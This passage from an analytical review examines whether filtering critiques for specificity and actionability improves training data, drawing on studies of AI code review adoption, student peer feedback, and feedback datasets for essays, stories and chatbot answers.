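Suppose each suitable pair adds one unit of value to training and each unsuitable pair takes away h units. Filtering is worthwhile if

h × (unsuitable pairs removed) > suitable pairs lost

In the audit's worked setting, filtering helps only if h, the harm a bad pair does relative to the good a good pair does, exceeds 80/136, or about 0.59. For Zhang's filter, which lost 69 good comments to remove 55 bad ones, h must exceed 1.25. Its precision was much higher, but it had fewer bad comments to remove. Zhang and colleagues defend the filter on the grounds that keeping poor comments does more harm than losing a few valuable ones, but the filter lost 39% of the valuable comments.

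This calculation gives every good pair equal value. That is too pessimistic for a large archive like Liu and colleagues', where training on a random third of the comments worked almost as well as training on all of them.

A filter can also save work for people who check critiques by hand. To collect 1,000 suitable pairs from data like the audit's, they would read about 1,925 unfiltered pairs, or 1,400 that had passed the worked filter. With GPT-4o-mini and the second prompt, they would read only about 1,170, but the filter would need an archive of more than 7,000 pairs to select that many.

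Disagreement between models can show where human checking is most useful. When all three of Na and Kim's open models agreed, their answer matched the human majority 95.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for their majority answer when they were divided. Developers could accept the unanimous answers and send the rest to people, but this would miss errors caused by a bias the models share, such as marking down questions.

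When critiques are scarce, a filter this inaccurate is hard to justify unless someone reads what it rejects. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues paid $23 for each piece of feedback with a corrected program. At that price, the 80 suitable pairs lost in the worked example would have cost $1,840. The same amount could pay a person, at the same hourly rate, to spend ten minutes on each of the 216 rejected pairs.

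## Whether feedback that is acted on makes the work better

Even a filter that identified specific, actionable critiques perfectly would be worth using only if those critiques did more good than the ones it dropped. The evidence that they do is mostly that programmers and students in some studies acted on such comments more often. But people also act on bad advice, and few researchers have checked whether the work improved.

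### Which AI comments programmers act on

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied 16 tools that post AI-written review comments on GitHub. Four had posted enough English comments on merged changes to show what the programmers did next. For comparison, Sun and colleagues collected 1,166 comments written by people in the same 51 projects over the same periods.

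A model first classified each comment as valid if it raised at least one specific and actionable point. This step was effectively a criteria filter, and it rejected praise, summaries of the code and advice such as "Suggest to test thoroughly". A second model then compared each valid comment with the later changes to the file and classified whether the programmer had addressed it. On 150 human-labelled comments, the two models together separated addressed comments from all the others with about 92% accuracy.

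After Sun and colleagues set aside 76 unclear cases, 3,879 valid comments remained, and programmers had addressed 25.1% of them. That average combines very different groups, as these figures (partly calculated from the published tables) show:

| Reviewer | Where it comments | Valid comments | Addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | On particular lines | 889 | 79% |
| ai-pr-reviewer, from the company CodeRabbit | On particular lines | 534 | 26% |
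| ai-codereviewer | On particular lines | 155 | 7% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | On a whole file | 1,681 | 7% |
| code-review-gpt | On a whole file | 620 | 1% |

Every comment in the table had passed the same test of specificity and actionability, but programmers addressed 79% of the human comments and only 9% of the AI ones. Something the criteria leave out must strongly affect whether programmers act on a comment. AI comments may have been wrong or trivial more often, or programmers may have ignored them because a machine wrote them. In 64% of their replies to AI comments they hadn't addressed, programmers defended the code as it was. That fits the view that the comments were wrong or trivial, but there were only 50 such replies. The AI comments also came from models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so newer tools may well do better.

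To see which features were associated with programmers addressing a comment, Sun and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 36 features of each comment and its setting. Its predictions of whether the programmer had addressed a comment were correct 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for always predicting no. The most important feature was whether a person had written the comment.

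Programmers were also more likely to address comments with a larger share of code. They addressed 4.2% of the AI comments that contained no code and 23.2% of those that were more than half code. For human comments, the figures were 71.2% and 89.9%. Sun and colleagues suggest that programmers can copy such code with very little effort. If so, the share of code measures how easy a comment is to act on, whether or not the suggested fix is right.

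The evidence for short comments is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The correlation between a comment's length and its effect on the model's prediction was −0.24, and Sun and colleagues say they mainly consider correlations stronger than 0.3. Length also isn't among the ten most important features for AI comments alone.

They also recommend attaching comments to particular lines, which is one half of specificity. The table isn't good evidence for that half, because most of the advantage of line comments comes from a single tool, CodeRabbit's. That tool differed in other ways too, including instructions of more than 400 words that told the model to avoid generalities. Another tool that comments on particular lines, ai-codereviewer, did no better on valid comments than ChatGPT-CodeReview, which comments on whole files.

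Adoption also varied with the programmer's experience on the project. Programmers with at most 30 earlier commits addressed 16.1% of the valid AI comments on their code, while those with more than 1,013 addressed 3.3%. Sun and colleagues conclude that AI reviews may be more helpful to newcomers. But newcomers may also adopt more comments because they are worse at spotting bad advice, and adoption rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

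In one exchange in the paper, an automated review comment was specific and actionable but wrong, and the tool corrected it only after a senior developer objected. A test checked that thinning out a dataset left fewer rows than before. CodeRabbit's tool recommended also checking that the first and last timestamps stayed exactly the same, and it supplied the code. The developer objected that rounding would make an exact check fail. The tool then proposed a check that allowed for small differences, and the developer adopted it.

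### What adopted suggestions did to the code

Sun and colleagues didn't measure how good the resulting changes were. A larger study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), partly measured this. It covers 278,790 review conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 GitHub projects, from 2022 to November 2025. AI agents started 56% of the conversations.

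The AI agents' comments were better in form than the human reviewers' comments. On code written by people, 87.7% of the agents' comments identified a weakness and proposed a correction without asking anything, compared with 31.3% of the human reviewers' comments. The human reviewers asked far more questions, and 31% of their comments on this code were attempts to understand the change.

Zhong and colleagues then looked only at suggestions that contained replacement code, 88,011 from AI agents and 25,673 from people. Authors adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones. Nearly every suggestion named the exact lines and gave the exact change, so both groups were about as specific and actionable as they can be, and those two criteria can't explain the gap of 40 percentage points.

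Knowledge of the project probably explains part of the gap. Code authors adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that passed on such knowledge, such as renamed classes and local conventions, but AI agents made too few of these suggestions to compare. Code authors also adopted 51.0% of the 1,354 human suggestions in comments that a model had classified as requests for clarification. A filter that dropped all these comments would lose several hundred changes that programmers wanted.

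To count as adopted, a suggestion had to be followed by a change to the same line that brought the code closer to the suggested version than to the original. Zhong and colleagues measured closeness by treating each piece of code as a set of terms:

s(f₁, f₂) = |f₁ ∩ f₂| / max(|f₁|, |f₂|)

The fraction is the number of terms the two pieces share divided by the number in the larger piece. Suppose the programmer who wrote the averaging function accepts the mistaken advice to divide by `len(scores) - 1`. Not counting punctuation, the old line has four terms and the new one has five. The new line scores 1 against the suggestion and 4/5, or 0.8, against the original. If nobody reverts the edit and the change is merged, the mistaken suggestion counts as adopted.

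The measure can also miss advice that helped. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but weren't adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect, and another 16.4% were unnecessary or raised a point the code already dealt with. But in 24.0% of cases, the programmer fixed the problem in a different way. Such a comment may have found a real fault and led to a better repair than the reviewer proposed, but a filter based on adopted suggestions would discard it. These shares don't apply to every suggestion that wasn't adopted, because more than 85% of the conversations that AI agents started ended without a reply.

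For 8,985 adopted suggestions, Zhong and colleagues computed 111 measures of the source file before and after the change. They applied each suggestion's edits separately, so that other changes to the file wouldn't affect the result. Human and AI suggestions differed significantly on nine measures, including these:

| Average change per adopted suggestion | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +0.087 | +0.241 |
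| Executable statements | +0.033 | +0.093 |
| Functions | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | −0.063 | +0.044 |

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, and every extra "if" adds one. People generally find complex code harder to maintain, so Zhong and colleagues advise reviewing AI suggestions carefully before adopting them. The differences between AI and human suggestions are small, though. Adopted AI suggestions added about one line of code for every four suggestions, and human ones added about one line for every eleven or twelve.

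These measures probably do not capture improvement at all. The correct fix for the averaging function checks whether the list is empty and returns None if it is. That adds two lines and one path, so the function becomes longer and more complex. The mistaken edit adds no lines and no paths, so it scores better on these measures than the correct fix.

The comparison is even harder because humans and AI agents made different mixes of suggestions. About 38% of the AI agents' suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of the human ones, calculated from the published counts. Repairing a defect often means adding a check, so AI suggestions might enlarge the code because more of them fix defects. It would be fairer to compare human defect fixes with AI defect fixes and to test whether they removed the defects. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover security weaknesses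 or how prone the code is to faults.

### Why merge rates don't settle it

Maintainers' decisions to merge a change might seem a better sign of quality, because somebody has judged the finished work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared merge rates for changes written by AI agents, grouped by who reviewed them. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the changes with comments only from AI reviewers (127 of 281) and 68.4% of those with comments only from people (804 of 1,176). Where both had commented, the rate was between 61% and 68%.

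The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that human comments caused more changes to succeed. People choose what to review, and they are more likely to spend time on a change they want. Suppose the comments have no effect, and maintainers merge 80% of the changes they want and 20% of the ones they don't. If they wanted 80% of the changes in the human group and 42% of those in the AI group, they would merge 68% and 45%, which are almost exactly the observed rates.

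Chowdhury and colleagues looked for a cause in the comments themselves. For the 98 changes with only AI reviews that maintainers had closed without merging, they calculated

signal ratio = comments on critical or important problems / all comments

In 59 of the 98, the ratio was at most 30%. They conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment. But they didn't calculate the ratio for the 127 merged changes that had only AI reviews, and those reviews might have been just as noisy. The ratio is also crude when there are few comments, since a change with a single comment can only score 0% or 100%.

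The fate of a change can also affect whether programmers act on feedback. Sun and colleagues found that programmers addressed only 3.0% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments on changes that were later closed without merging. In some of these cases the comment was valid, but the programmers had little reason to address it because they abandoned the change when its whole approach didn't solve the underlying problem.

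To find out whether comments help, researchers would need to assign them at random, for example by withholding half of an AI reviewer's comments and comparing the bugs that turn up later. The merge rate would be a poor measure of whether comments help, because a reviewer lowers it by correctly persuading the maintainers to reject a bad change.

### Students and their classmates' comments

Education researchers have studied a similar problem in essays, where they can compare two drafts and trace each change to a comment. In 2005, students in an American history course at the University of Pittsburgh wrote papers of six to eight pages, and six classmates reviewed each paper anonymously. Nelson and Schunn (2009), in *The nature of feedback*, split the reviews of 24 of these papers into 1,073 separate points. Coders recorded each point's features and whether the student had acted on it in the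 second draft.

Some students had also written replies to their reviewers. From these, the coders judged whether the student had understood the problem that a comment described. The results for four features were:

| Feature of the comment | Acted on: with the feature | Acted on: without it | Problem understood: with the feature | Problem understood: without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a solution | 58% | 48% | 82% | 68% |
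| Gives the location | 55% | 54% | 83% | 59% |
| Explains the problem | 52% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Concerns the whole paper | 54% | 60% | 72% | 84% |

Offering a solution was the only one of ten features clearly associated with adoption, and that result could be due to chance. If none of the features had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level.

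Giving the location made a large difference to whether students understood a comment, but almost none to whether they acted on it. Yet students acted on 69% of the comments whose problem they had understood and 46% of the others. If location raises understanding by 24 percentage points, and understanding raises adoption by 23, then location should raise adoption by only about 5.5 points (0.24 × 0.23). The standard error of the observed difference is nearly 5 points, so an effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed, and the study doesn't show that giving the location is useless.

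Students acted on 71% of the solutions they agreed with, but also on 58% of those they had openly disagreed with. The second figure is based on only 19 comments, and the difference could be chance. Nelson and Schunn suggest that inexperienced writers may lack the confidence to judge advice and so follow whatever they understand. These students had another reason to follow their classmates' advice, because only their classmates graded the papers.

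Two experts checked the comments in this course and agreed with more than 92% of them, so there was little bad advice to follow. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when advice is wrong. Nelson and Schunn also didn't measure whether the second drafts were better.

A larger study, Wu and Schunn's *From feedback to revisions*, had a somewhat different result. It followed 185 students at two American high schools who wrote essays analysing the rhetoric of a short passage. Four classmates reviewed each essay using detailed guidelines. Students were more likely to act on a comment that explained the problem, even after Wu and Schunn adjusted for the comment's length, the quality of the first draft and other differences.

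Wu and Schunn report this effect as an odds ratio of 1.78. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If students act on half of the comments that lack an explanation, the odds for those comments are 1. The odds for comments with an explanation would then be 1.78, which is a probability of 1.78 / 2.78, or 64%.

Wu and Schunn found that specific solutions made students more likely to understand both the problem and the remedy, but had no clear direct effect on whether they acted. The difference from Nelson and Schunn's 2009 result may be partly because the earlier study also counted general advice, such as "add more evidence", as a solution. Wu and Schunn counted only specific solutions, such as "quote the second paragraph here".

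Explanations made students more likely to act on a comment, but hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made them less likely to. For comments that described a problem without offering advice, hedging had an odds ratio of 0.62, enough to lower adoption from 50% to 38%. The effect remained after Wu and Schunn accounted for whether the student had understood and agreed with the comment. They think confident wording may persuade people without their noticing.

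Any filter trained on records of which comments were acted on would learn to favor confident comments, whether or not the reviewer had grounds for confidence.

Students with better first drafts were less likely to agree with the solutions they received, and less likely to act on comments in general. Wu and Schunn can't tell whether strong writers recognise poor advice or resist criticism. A rejected comment on a strong essay might therefore be wrong, unnecessary or unwelcome, and an archive that records only the rejection doesn't show which.

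Vague comments are hard to study this way because the people labelling them often can't tell whether anyone acted on them. Nelson and Schunn left out 18 comments for this reason, and Wu and Schunn left out 12% of theirs. Sun and colleagues also excluded comments without a specific point from their analysis of what leads to adoption. All three studies therefore compare comments that were already fairly clear. If vague comments rarely led to changes, the studies understate the benefit of clarity. They also leave out any cases where a vague comment led an author to reread and rewrite a paragraph.

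### Rating the advice itself

In *When peers agree, do students listen?*, Wu and Schunn addressed improvement more directly by separating a comment's quality from its wording. They defined quality by whether following the comment would meaningfully improve the essay. They treated explanations, praise and detailed suggestions as features of the wording, which might persuade a student to follow bad advice as well as good.

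They also noted that a true comment can be worth very little. For example, a reviewer may correctly suggest moving one sentence in an essay that is badly organised throughout. That comment would pass a check for correctness, as well as a test of specificity and actionability.

An analysis of almost 2,000 comments to 107 high school students found that the students were much more likely to act on high-quality comments, after adjusting for the comments' features. This is probably the best evidence that records of which comments people acted on contain information about the comments' quality, at least when recipients can judge the advice for themselves.

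But students were also more likely to act on a comment when several classmates had made the same point, whether the comment was good or low-quality. Wu and Schunn's explanation is partly reassuring. Low-quality comments often overlapped with high-quality comments on the same issue, so a student who seemed to act on a low-quality comment may have been acting on a better one.

An archive of critiques would have the same problem. Suppose one reviewer writes "this function needs work" and another writes that it divides by zero when the list is empty. The author fixes the crash. A rule that looks for nearby changes would credit both comments, although only the second was needed. Developers would have to compare comments on the same lines to decide which one caused the edit.

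The quality ratings are judgements about what would happen if a student followed the advice, but students may follow good advice badly. A student told to connect the evidence to the thesis, for example, may add two clumsy sentences that make the paragraph worse. Measuring improvement therefore also requires judging the new draft.

Some researchers have measured how much drafts improve, and the results are discouraging for adoption as a criterion. Wu and Schunn describe a study in which Huisman and colleagues (2018) asked students how adequate they found their classmates' feedback and how willing they were to improve their work because of it. Students rated both higher when the comments contained explanations. Neither rating was significantly correlated with how much the essays improved between the first draft and the last.

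In an experiment by Strijbos and colleagues (2010), which Wu and Schunn also discuss, the features of the feedback again changed what students thought of it, and their opinions again did not predict how well they revised. Wu and Schunn give reasons for caution. The students in the 2010 experiment corrected surface errors that a researcher had planted in a text, which is easier than repairing one's own argument. Huisman and colleagues measured the improvement of whole essays, so the effects of other comments may have hidden the effect of any one comment. These studies are therefore not strong evidence that students' opinions of feedback are unrelated to how well they revise.

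Still, both results matter for a criteria filter, which depends on the features it selects for leading to better work. In the studies that checked, features that made a comment seem helpful, or made people willing to act on it, didn't reliably improve the work.

Peer feedback does help students in higher education learn, according to several meta-analyses cited by Yang and Schunn (2026). Students who receive it write better than those who receive no feedback or assess themselves. But the benefits vary greatly between studies, courses, assignments and types of comment, so an average gain doesn't show which comments produced it.

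Some of the gain may come from giving comments rather than receiving them. Yang and Schunn point out that students who give feedback benefit especially. A student who has just noticed that four classmates' essays lack a counterargument may go back and add one to their own. If a comment on their essay also asked for a counterargument, the comment will seem to have prompted the change.

### Small changes and important ones

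Even if every comment were correct, adoption would favour small requests. The expected benefit of a comment is roughly

expected improvement = P(acted on) × average improvement when acted on

Adoption records provide only the first factor. In Nelson and Schunn's data, students acted on 60% of local comments (those about a single paragraph, sentence or word) and 54% of global comments (those about the whole paper). The difference could be chance, but suppose it is real, and that following a local comment adds one point to the mark while following a global one adds three. The expected gain is then 0.6 points for a local comment and 1.62 for a global one, so a filter that ranked comments by adoption would put them in the wrong order.

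Nelson and Schunn suggest that earlier studies may disagree about the scope of feedback because global comments improve a paper more when writers follow them, while local comments are easier to follow. Kim and colleagues found much the same with models. In the story, the reviser could carry out local edits but only fragments of a larger redesign.

The timing of advice may also matter. Nelson and Schunn cite a study of tenth-graders by Tseng and Tsai (2006) in which advice about missing material was associated with better writing between the first and second drafts, but not between the second and third. Comments that directly corrected errors made no difference between the first two drafts and were associated with worse writing between the second and third. A direct correction is about as specific and actionable as feedback on an essay can be. One study of school students can't establish that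 corrections do harm, but it shows that a comment can be specific and actionable without the essay improving.

Developers who want to use old critiques could partly correct for this by comparing comments that ask for changes of similar size, address similarly experienced authors and come from reviewers whom those authors have equal reason to trust. Adoption is probably more informative in such comparisons. Comparing a correction to one sentence with a request to rebuild an argument mostly measures the effort each change takes, as does comparing a snippet of replacement code with a warning about a program's design.

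Better work on one task also doesn't guarantee better work on the next. Wu and Schunn (2021) distinguish improving a document from writing better on new tasks, and note that most studies of peer review have measured only improvement in the document. Nelson and Schunn cite evidence that feedback without explanations can improve performance on the current task without producing any learning that carries over. Explanations could therefore be worth keeping in critiques used to train a model, even when they don't affect whether the original author changed the text.

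## What differs when the critiques concern open-ended text

Code reviewers have lines to point at, tests to run and colleagues who know the project's conventions. People who comment on essays, stories and chat answers lack some or all of these, and each missing one changes which comments a filter for specificity and actionability would select.

### Faults that have no line

The averaging function crashes because of its last line, and a reviewer can attach a comment there. An essay, by contrast, might set out to show that a four-day week saves companies money, then spend three paragraphs showing that employees enjoy it. Every sentence may be true and well written, but the essay's stated aim doesn't match the rest of its text. A rule that requires an exact location would therefore favour a reviewer who criticised one clumsy sentence over one who pointed out the mismatch.

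In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models notice local and scattered faults. They damaged each of 326 short stories in three ways: translating it into German and back ten times, swapping two neighbouring sentences, or deleting one sentence. In one story, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take a photograph, the stranger agrees, and the photograph becomes their favourite. After a swap, it becomes their favourite before the stranger agrees to take it, although each sentence is fine by itself.

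Eight models commented on the stories, and three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. On a scale from 0 to 1, the feedback scored 0.58 for repairing damage from translation, which mostly affects wording, compared with 0.38 for swapped sentences and 0.37 for deleted ones. A deleted sentence is the extreme case because a comment can't point to missing text. Some deletions may have done little harm. The best models tested were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models would probably do better.

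Feedback can also be specific to a story without improving it or addressing its biggest problem. GPT-4's feedback was rated 0.94 for being specific to the story, 0.83 for whether following it would improve the story, and 0.76 for addressing the story's biggest problem.

### Nothing to run

A test can settle a disagreement between a programmer and a reviewer about `len(scores) - 1`, but open-ended text often has no such test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran into this problem when they planted errors in answers. Annotators checked 96 of the altered answers and found that the planted error had made the answer invalid in 92% of cases on technical prompts, but in only 59% (19 of 32) on creative writing prompts. Reversing cause and effect in an explanation of inflation makes it false, but a story is no less correct if the dog finds the family instead of the family finding the dog.

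Open-ended text has no tests to run, so researchers ask readers whether a suggestion would help. Rashkin and colleagues measured agreement among their raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.61 on whether a comment was specific to the story, 0.40 on whether following it would improve the story, and 0.33 on whether it addressed the biggest problem. Raters therefore agreed most on specificity, which is the least informative of the three about a comment's value. Specificity was also easier to judge here than in the peer-review studies, because raters only had to decide whether the comment belonged to this story.

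### A draft nobody has to keep

A programmer usually wants to keep the submitted code, and other code may already depend on it, so reviewers ask for small repairs. A chatbot can instead replace its whole answer in seconds.

In their study of chatbot users' complaints, Liu and colleagues also compared new answers based on the complaint and the old draft with new answers written from scratch. A reward model preferred the first kind 19% of the time when it wasn't shown the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. The complaint helped the answering model meet that user's wishes, but the old draft seems to have held it back in other ways. The drafts came from weaker models than the new answers did, so starting from scratch had an unusually large advantage.

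Some critiques of open-ended text apply only to one draft. "Cut the third paragraph" is specific and actionable, but it is useless once that paragraph is gone, whereas "I asked about JavaScript and you answered about Java" applies to every future attempt. Anyone training a model to write better first answers may therefore want the more general kind of comment. A critic model can learn from both, because it will always have a draft in front of it.

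### Readers who disagree

Two readers can disagree about whether to cut "She missed her husband terribly" from the story about Marta, and neither has to be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues' raters agreed least (an alpha of 0.15) on whether a story that a model had called perfect needed no changes.

Dataset builders often treat disagreement as error. *HelpSteer3* keeps feedback from the three annotators whose overall verdicts are closest, because an early inspection suggested that outliers tended to be wrong. That makes sense for a question about tax law. Where readers differ in taste, though, a demand for agreement exaggerates the majority's view. Suppose 60% of readers would cut Marta's third sentence and 40% would keep it, and a filter accepts advice only when three random readers agree:

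P(all say cut) = 0.6³ = 0.216

P(all say keep) = 0.4³ = 0.064

Of the advice that passes the filter, 77% is to cut (0.216 / 0.280), so the training data would show a much stronger consensus than exists. The same arithmetic applies to the agreement step in RLBFF when the feedback concerns taste.

### Short comments between strangers

A colleague who receives a vague-looking comment like "Nit: naming" can learn exactly what to change from the project's style guide or the surrounding code. A chatbot user who writes "too long" shares no such guide with the model. The user might be reading on a phone, want only the final number, or dislike the introduction.

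Some groups of writers share their own conventions. In a fiction workshop, "show, don't tell" might be all the writer of Marta's story needs to hear. A filter that looks only at wording would undervalue such remarks, but a model can't learn much from them unless it knows the convention too. Critiques that will be used outside the group that produced them need to include the standard they apply, for instance by explaining that the second cup already conveys the grief.

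For schoolwork, a rubric can partly serve this purpose by describing what an essay at each score level looks like. One of the clearest tests of filtered feedback on prose uses rubrics this way.

### Filtered feedback for essay scorers

*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) rates feedback on student essays for specificity, helpfulness and validity. Helpfulness is close to actionability, since it measures whether the student could use the advice to revise. Specificity and validity differ more from their code review counterparts than their names suggest.

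To build training data for the specificity rating, Chu and colleagues calculated

specificity = 2FC / (F + C)

where F is the share of feedback sentences that refer to the essay and C is the share of essay sentences that the feedback refers to. Imagine a 20-sentence essay and four sentences of feedback, all about one weak sentence. F is 1 and C is 0.05, so the score is about 0.10. Feedback that touches on half the essay, in half of its own sentences, scores 0.50. The formula rewards breadth, whereas a code reviewer is specific when a comment singles out one place.

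Validity measures whether the feedback fits the rubric's description of the score that a human gave the essay. The model that rates validity receives the description and the feedback, but not the essay. It can therefore catch praise for a failing essay, but it can't check a claim that the essay's second paragraph contradicts its first.

For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote eight pieces of feedback on each quality of each essay, such as word choice or organization. Chu and colleagues picked the pieces with the highest and lowest average across the three ratings. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to score essays and write feedback, using either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated feedback. The table shows how well the models' scores agreed with human ones, measured by a kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Some averages are calculated from the published results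 for each quality.

| Training data | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores only | 0.528 | 0.689 |
| Scores and the worst feedback | 0.562 | 0.676 |
| Scores and the best feedback | 0.580 | 0.692 |
| Scores and the feedback GPT-5.1 judged best | 0.561 | 0.681 |

The best feedback beat the worst by 3.2% for Llama and 2.2% for Qwen (the paper gives 1.6% for Qwen, which doesn't match its scores). Compared with using no feedback, Qwen gained only 0.003, which may be due to chance because its results varied by about 0.02.

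Selecting feedback for Qwen by specificity and helpfulness, the two ratings closest to the code review criteria, gave 0.684, slightly worse than training on scores alone. Adding validity raised it to 0.692. These differences are also small, but they do not support using the two criteria without checking whether the feedback fits the essay's quality.

The gains were largest for conventions such as spelling and punctuation, at 7.6% for Llama and 5.8% for Qwen. The gains for organization were 0.9% and 0.3%. Chu and colleagues attribute this gap to the rubric, whose descriptions of organization are broad and hard to tell apart. The result also fits the idea that feedback is easier to make specific when the fault is at an identifiable point in the text.

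All the feedback in this experiment was machine-written, and the models were trained to score essays, not to write them. In a separate test that came closer to writing, a very small model revised 300 essays twice, once with the best feedback and once with the worst. Education experts preferred the revision based on the best feedback 70% of the time. This is good evidence that using the three ratings together can identify feedback that helps a weak writer. But the test compared the best feedback with the worst, and the benefit of filtering over typical feedback would be smaller.

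A model needed special training to apply the ratings. Chu and colleagues trained a small model that picked the more helpful of two pieces of feedback, as judged by experts, 86% of the time. GPT-5.1, given only instructions and examples, did so at most 62% of the time.

### Human feedback on general answers

People wrote the critiques in HelpSteer3, so they are closer to those a developer might want to filter. NVIDIA asked annotators for 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful a response was. Each critique had to begin by rating the response as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Annotators saw two responses to each request before finalising their feedback, which discouraged harshness over small faults. They could check facts online but couldn't use language models. The instructions didn't require them to propose a fix.

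After choosing the three annotators who agreed most, NVIDIA's researchers dropped responses on which even those three disagreed widely. This left 81,642 responses with feedback to imitate. For the editing data, they also dropped responses that most annotators had found perfect, which need no editing, or not helpful at all, which need a complete rewrite. Finally, they used a language model to compare each piece of feedback with the editor's summary of the changes, and removed feedback that the editor seemed to have ignored. This left 14,461 edited responses.

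The last check is an adoption filter, so it may reject correct and important feedback that an editor ignored. In early rounds, some editors ignored the feedback and made changes of their own. The researchers looked at samples of these disagreements and found that the people who had written the feedback were right much more often than the editors. They suspect that editors avoided faults that would take a lot of work to fix.

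In the published example, the request was "Tourism marriage", and the answer explained destination weddings in eight numbered points. One annotator called it perfect, another praised it for making sense of an unclear request, and a third said that the point about "unique experiences" was too generic to include. The edit that NVIDIA labelled good deleted that point and changed nothing else. The edit labelled bad deleted that point and another, and added that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad. A reader planning a wedding might well prefer the bad edit. The labels measure whether editors followed the feedback, so an edit could be labelled good without improving the answer.

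The researchers trained one model to write feedback and another to edit responses with it. They also trained an editor that received no feedback, so comparing the two editors shows what the feedback added. All three rows below start from the same 70-billion-parameter model's responses, and the editors had learned only by imitation.

| Response | AlpacaEval 2.0 (easy requests) | Arena Hard (hard requests) |
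|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Edited with feedback | 64.4 | 86.4 |

On easy requests, the editor did better without feedback. On hard ones, many of which involve code, feedback raised the score by 1.9 points, though the margin of error on each score is about 1.5. Feedback may matter most where a general effort to improve the text isn't enough.

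HelpSteer3 also uses a very crude filter for useful feedback. Much of the feedback model's output described a response without saying what could be better, and on average only about two of the pieces passed to the editor contained useful criticism. The researchers generated more feedback and ranked it by how often it used the words "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" and "but". With an editor that had also been trained with reinforcement learning, increasing the number of useful pieces from 2 to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. This suggests that criticism helps an editor more than description does, but the editor also received much more feedback, so better selection may not explain the gain.

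In a small human test of the full system, annotators judged 16 responses better than the originals, 7 worse and 21 about the same. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The system also wrote several drafts and used a reward model to choose among the edited versions, so any improvement can't be attributed to the feedback alone. NVIDIA also didn't train a feedback model on unfiltered data, which would have shown what effect the quality checks had.

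### What counts as a good story or plan

Ye and Benton instead let one expert define taste. For stories, the expert was Claude Opus 4.1, which was told to value coherence and technique, to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musing, and to have no preference about themes. It had to discuss strengths and weaknesses in detail, citing particular lines and discussing the experience of reading the whole story. For plans of AI safety experiments, the newer Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a report on strengths, weaknesses and omissions. A score of 50 out of 100 meant a plan that a typical researcher in the field might write.

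These critiques are specific, but the instructions never ask for a change to the text. No such request was needed, because the critiques were used to teach a smaller model how to judge. The writing model trained on that judge's scores until the developers saw from the expert's ratings, or expected, that new critiques were due. The judge then learned from the new critiques, and training continued.

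Ye and Benton report how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

gap recovered = (score after training − score before) / (best achievable score − score before)

Training directly on the expert's scores gives the best achievable result, but takes up to about 100,000 of them. It raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. For stories, an untrained judge recovered 8% of that gain, or about 3 points. Judges trained on written critiques recovered about 80%, or 31 points, with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings than direct training. For plans, the trained judges recovered the whole gain with 10 times fewer gradings.

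Training the judge on critiques alone worked as well as training it on critiques and the expert's scores. A judge trained only on scores was less robust and failed within 200 training steps of each update. Detailed reasons are therefore valuable for training a judge even when they imply no edit, and an actionability filter could remove much of the feedback needed to train one. The experiment doesn't show that people would enjoy the stories more, because the expert whose taste the judge learned also measured the success. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

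In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained models to write feedback. They rewarded three qualities: priority (addressing the story's most serious problem), specificity (fitting this story and not others) and actionability, which they define as whether following the feedback would make the story better. Applied to code review, this definition of actionability would require predicting whether a comment leads to an improvement, so a comment could imply a clear edit and still fail.

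Three small models supplied the rewards, having learned to predict the ratings that Rashkin and colleagues had collected. Their predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and 0.54 for priority. Five people with experience of writing or editing then scored 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5:

| Source of the feedback | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructive overall |
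|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), untrained | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 2, rewarded for all three | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma 2, rewarded for actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Specificity was almost at its maximum before training, so it could hardly separate good feedback from bad. Its correlation with the overall rating was 0.23, compared with 0.45 for priority and 0.56 for actionability. Rewarding actionability alone also worked better than rewarding all three. But this doesn't support the code review criterion, because raters who thought that advice would improve a story would naturally call it constructive. The five raters also agreed only modestly (an alpha of 0.31), and nobody revised a story to check whether the advice improved it as they predicted.

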